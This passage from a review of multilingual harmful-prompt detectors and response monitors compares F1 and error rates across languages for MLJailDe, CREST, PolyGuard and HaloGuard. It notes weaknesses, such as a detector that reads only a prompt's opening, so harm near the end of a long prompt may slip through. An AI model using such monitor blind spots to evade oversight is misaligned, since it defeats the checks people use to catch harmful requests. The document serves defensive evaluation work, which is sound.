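To test the detector on unseen languages, the team left one language out of the training data at a time. F1 averaged 97.1% but was 87.7% for Burmese, where the detector missed five of 30 jailbreaks. Seven of the ten languages are from South Asia, so when the team left out Telugu, for example, training still included the related languages Tamil and Malayalam. The attacks were not new either, because they came from the same collection as those used in training.

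MLJailDe may also recognise the template of a jailbreak more than the request inside it. It reads at most 512 tokens, while the prompts in its speed test averaged 1,526, so it often classifies a prompt from its opening alone. The opening may be enough to identify a familiar template, but that is little evidence that the detector would catch plainly worded harmful requests or harm near the end of a long prompt. The detector needs little computing power, though. It took 29 minutes to train on two graphics processors and then screened 38 prompts per second.

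### Thirteen training languages for a hundred

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to avoid collecting examples in every language. They translated the MultiJail prompts into 100 languages, averaged the embeddings for each language, and sorted the averages into eight clusters. Because the prompts have the same content in every language, differences between the averages reflect the language and the translation. They chose 13 languages with plenty of text, one or two from each cluster, and translated the Aegis 2.0 training data into them to train a classifier.

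Training on a related language worked well. A version trained only on Hindi reached an average F1 of 83.9 in Assamese and 86.1 in Sindhi, compared with 84.7 and 85.6 for versions trained directly on those languages. Across six languages of the Hindi cluster, training on Hindi gave 86.3, compared with 82.7 for training on Chinese. In the East and Southeast Asian cluster, training on Chinese scored less than a point higher than training on Hindi, so choosing a language from the same cluster doesn't always matter much.

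These are F1 scores for the larger of the two final models in English and six of the 11 low-resource languages tested. None of the low-resource languages were in its safety training data.

| Language | Average of six tests | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| English | 86.3 | 78.1 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| Marathi | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 68.6 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 71.5 |
| Pashto | 83.7 | 73.7 |
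| Icelandic | 82.6 | 74.4 |

The average scores for low-resource languages are almost as high as those for English, but three of the six tests contain only harmful prompts, so false alarms don't lower the scores on them. On JailbreakBench, where half of the requests are harmless, flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.7, so the model's 68.6 in Thai is barely better. On HarmBench, which has only harmful requests, the smaller model's F1 scores imply a recall of 68% in English and 84% in Javanese. The model is unlikely to be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Javanese than in English, and may just flag Javanese text more readily.

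Nearly all the non-English text in training and in these tests is machine-translated. On two sets that people collected in the languages themselves, the larger model's F1 was 81.8 for Indian languages and 56.8 for Cultural Kaleidoscope, which covers harms specific to particular cultures. Bansal and Mishra say the lower score shows the limits of relying on translation.

### Seventeen languages and a round of corrections

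PolyGuardMix is a larger training set, with 1.9 million examples in 17 languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Thai. The PolyGuardPrompts benchmark has about 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Both combine translations of WildGuardMix, an English collection, with real multilingual conversations, so a guard trained on PolyGuardMix and tested on PolyGuardPrompts is tested on new examples that resemble its training data.

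The HaloGuard family has results on this benchmark for both prompts and responses. HaloGuard 1.0 checks prompts and was trained on its own translated data in 46 languages. An early version was trained on translations of harmful prompts only, so it learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and confidently flagged "the weather is nice today" in Chinese. The developers then added matching translations of harmless prompts.

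*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a chatbot's response as the chatbot writes it. The monitor is embedding-based because it computes a harm score from the activations at each token. Its multilingual version was trained on 1.06 million responses in PolyGuardMix. The table compares the smaller HaloGuard 1.0 model with the multilingual version.

| Language | 1.0: harmless prompts flagged | 1.0: harmful prompts missed | 2.0: harmless responses flagged | 2.0: harmful responses missed |
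|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Ten other European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 12.8% | 22.2% |

The *HaloGuard 1.0* paper labels the last two groups "Southeast Asian" and "Indic" and describes the figures as an internal test. But the figures almost certainly come from PolyGuardPrompts, because the paper's overall averages are exactly what that benchmark's 17 languages would give if Thai were the only Southeast Asian language and Hindi the only Indic one.

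HaloGuard 1.0 was trained on data that included Hindi and Thai, but it still flags about two thirds of harmless prompts in those languages. Raising the threshold for flagging would help only a little. If its verdicts came from scores that followed bell curves of equal width for harmful and harmless prompts, the two averages would be 3.5 standard deviations apart in English and 1.1 in Hindi. A threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts would then catch about 88% of harmful prompts in English and 11% in Hindi. The developers reach a similar conclusion and call for more training examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless text.

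Lenin and colleagues report that a later version of their multilingual monitor missed 76% fewer harmful responses than an earlier one (360, down from 1,531) and raised 26% fewer false alarms (1,482, down from 1,999). The improvement came from a second round of training on examples designed to correct the monitor's mistakes. The team then averaged the weights of the models from before and after that round. Multilingual training doesn't explain the improvement, because the earlier version had already been trained on all 17 languages and still missed 32% of the harmful responses.

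The examples for that round were modelled on the monitor's errors on PolyGuardPrompts, the same benchmark used to measure the improvement, so the final F1 of 83.1 probably overstates performance on new text. An operator can still use the approach by collecting errors from live traffic, writing new examples of the same kinds, and testing on traffic not used in the first two steps.

### Using the repairs on specialist text

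None of these studies reports separate results for medical, legal or financial text. HaloGuard 1.0's training data include harmless counterparts to harmful prompts. Some of these counterparts are written from a legal or clinical point of view, but the results don't show whether they reduced false alarms for lawyers or doctors.

Translation doesn't directly help when a pharmacist already writes in English. A language model could restate technical requests in plain words before the monitor scores them, much as Lu and colleagues' system summarises posts before comparing them. This might expose the deception in the analyst's question about haircuts, if the model knows the word's financial meaning. Like translation, restating requests would add delay and risk softening them.

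Editing the embeddings is less promising for specialist fields than for languages. A request usually keeps its meaning when it is translated, so removing information about its language from the embedding loses little. But a text's subject is part of its meaning, and a monitor that ignored whether a text was about drug doses would be worse at recognising a request for help with poisoning someone.

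Retraining has the best support, because specialist examples improved Choi and colleagues' guard on their own test. But the choice of examples matters. Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding harmful responses on the same topics. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points, apparently because the monitor had learned to treat whole topics as safe. A hospital that retrained its monitor only on pharmacists' harmless questions could have the same problem, so it would also need to include harmful requests about the same drugs in the same professional language.
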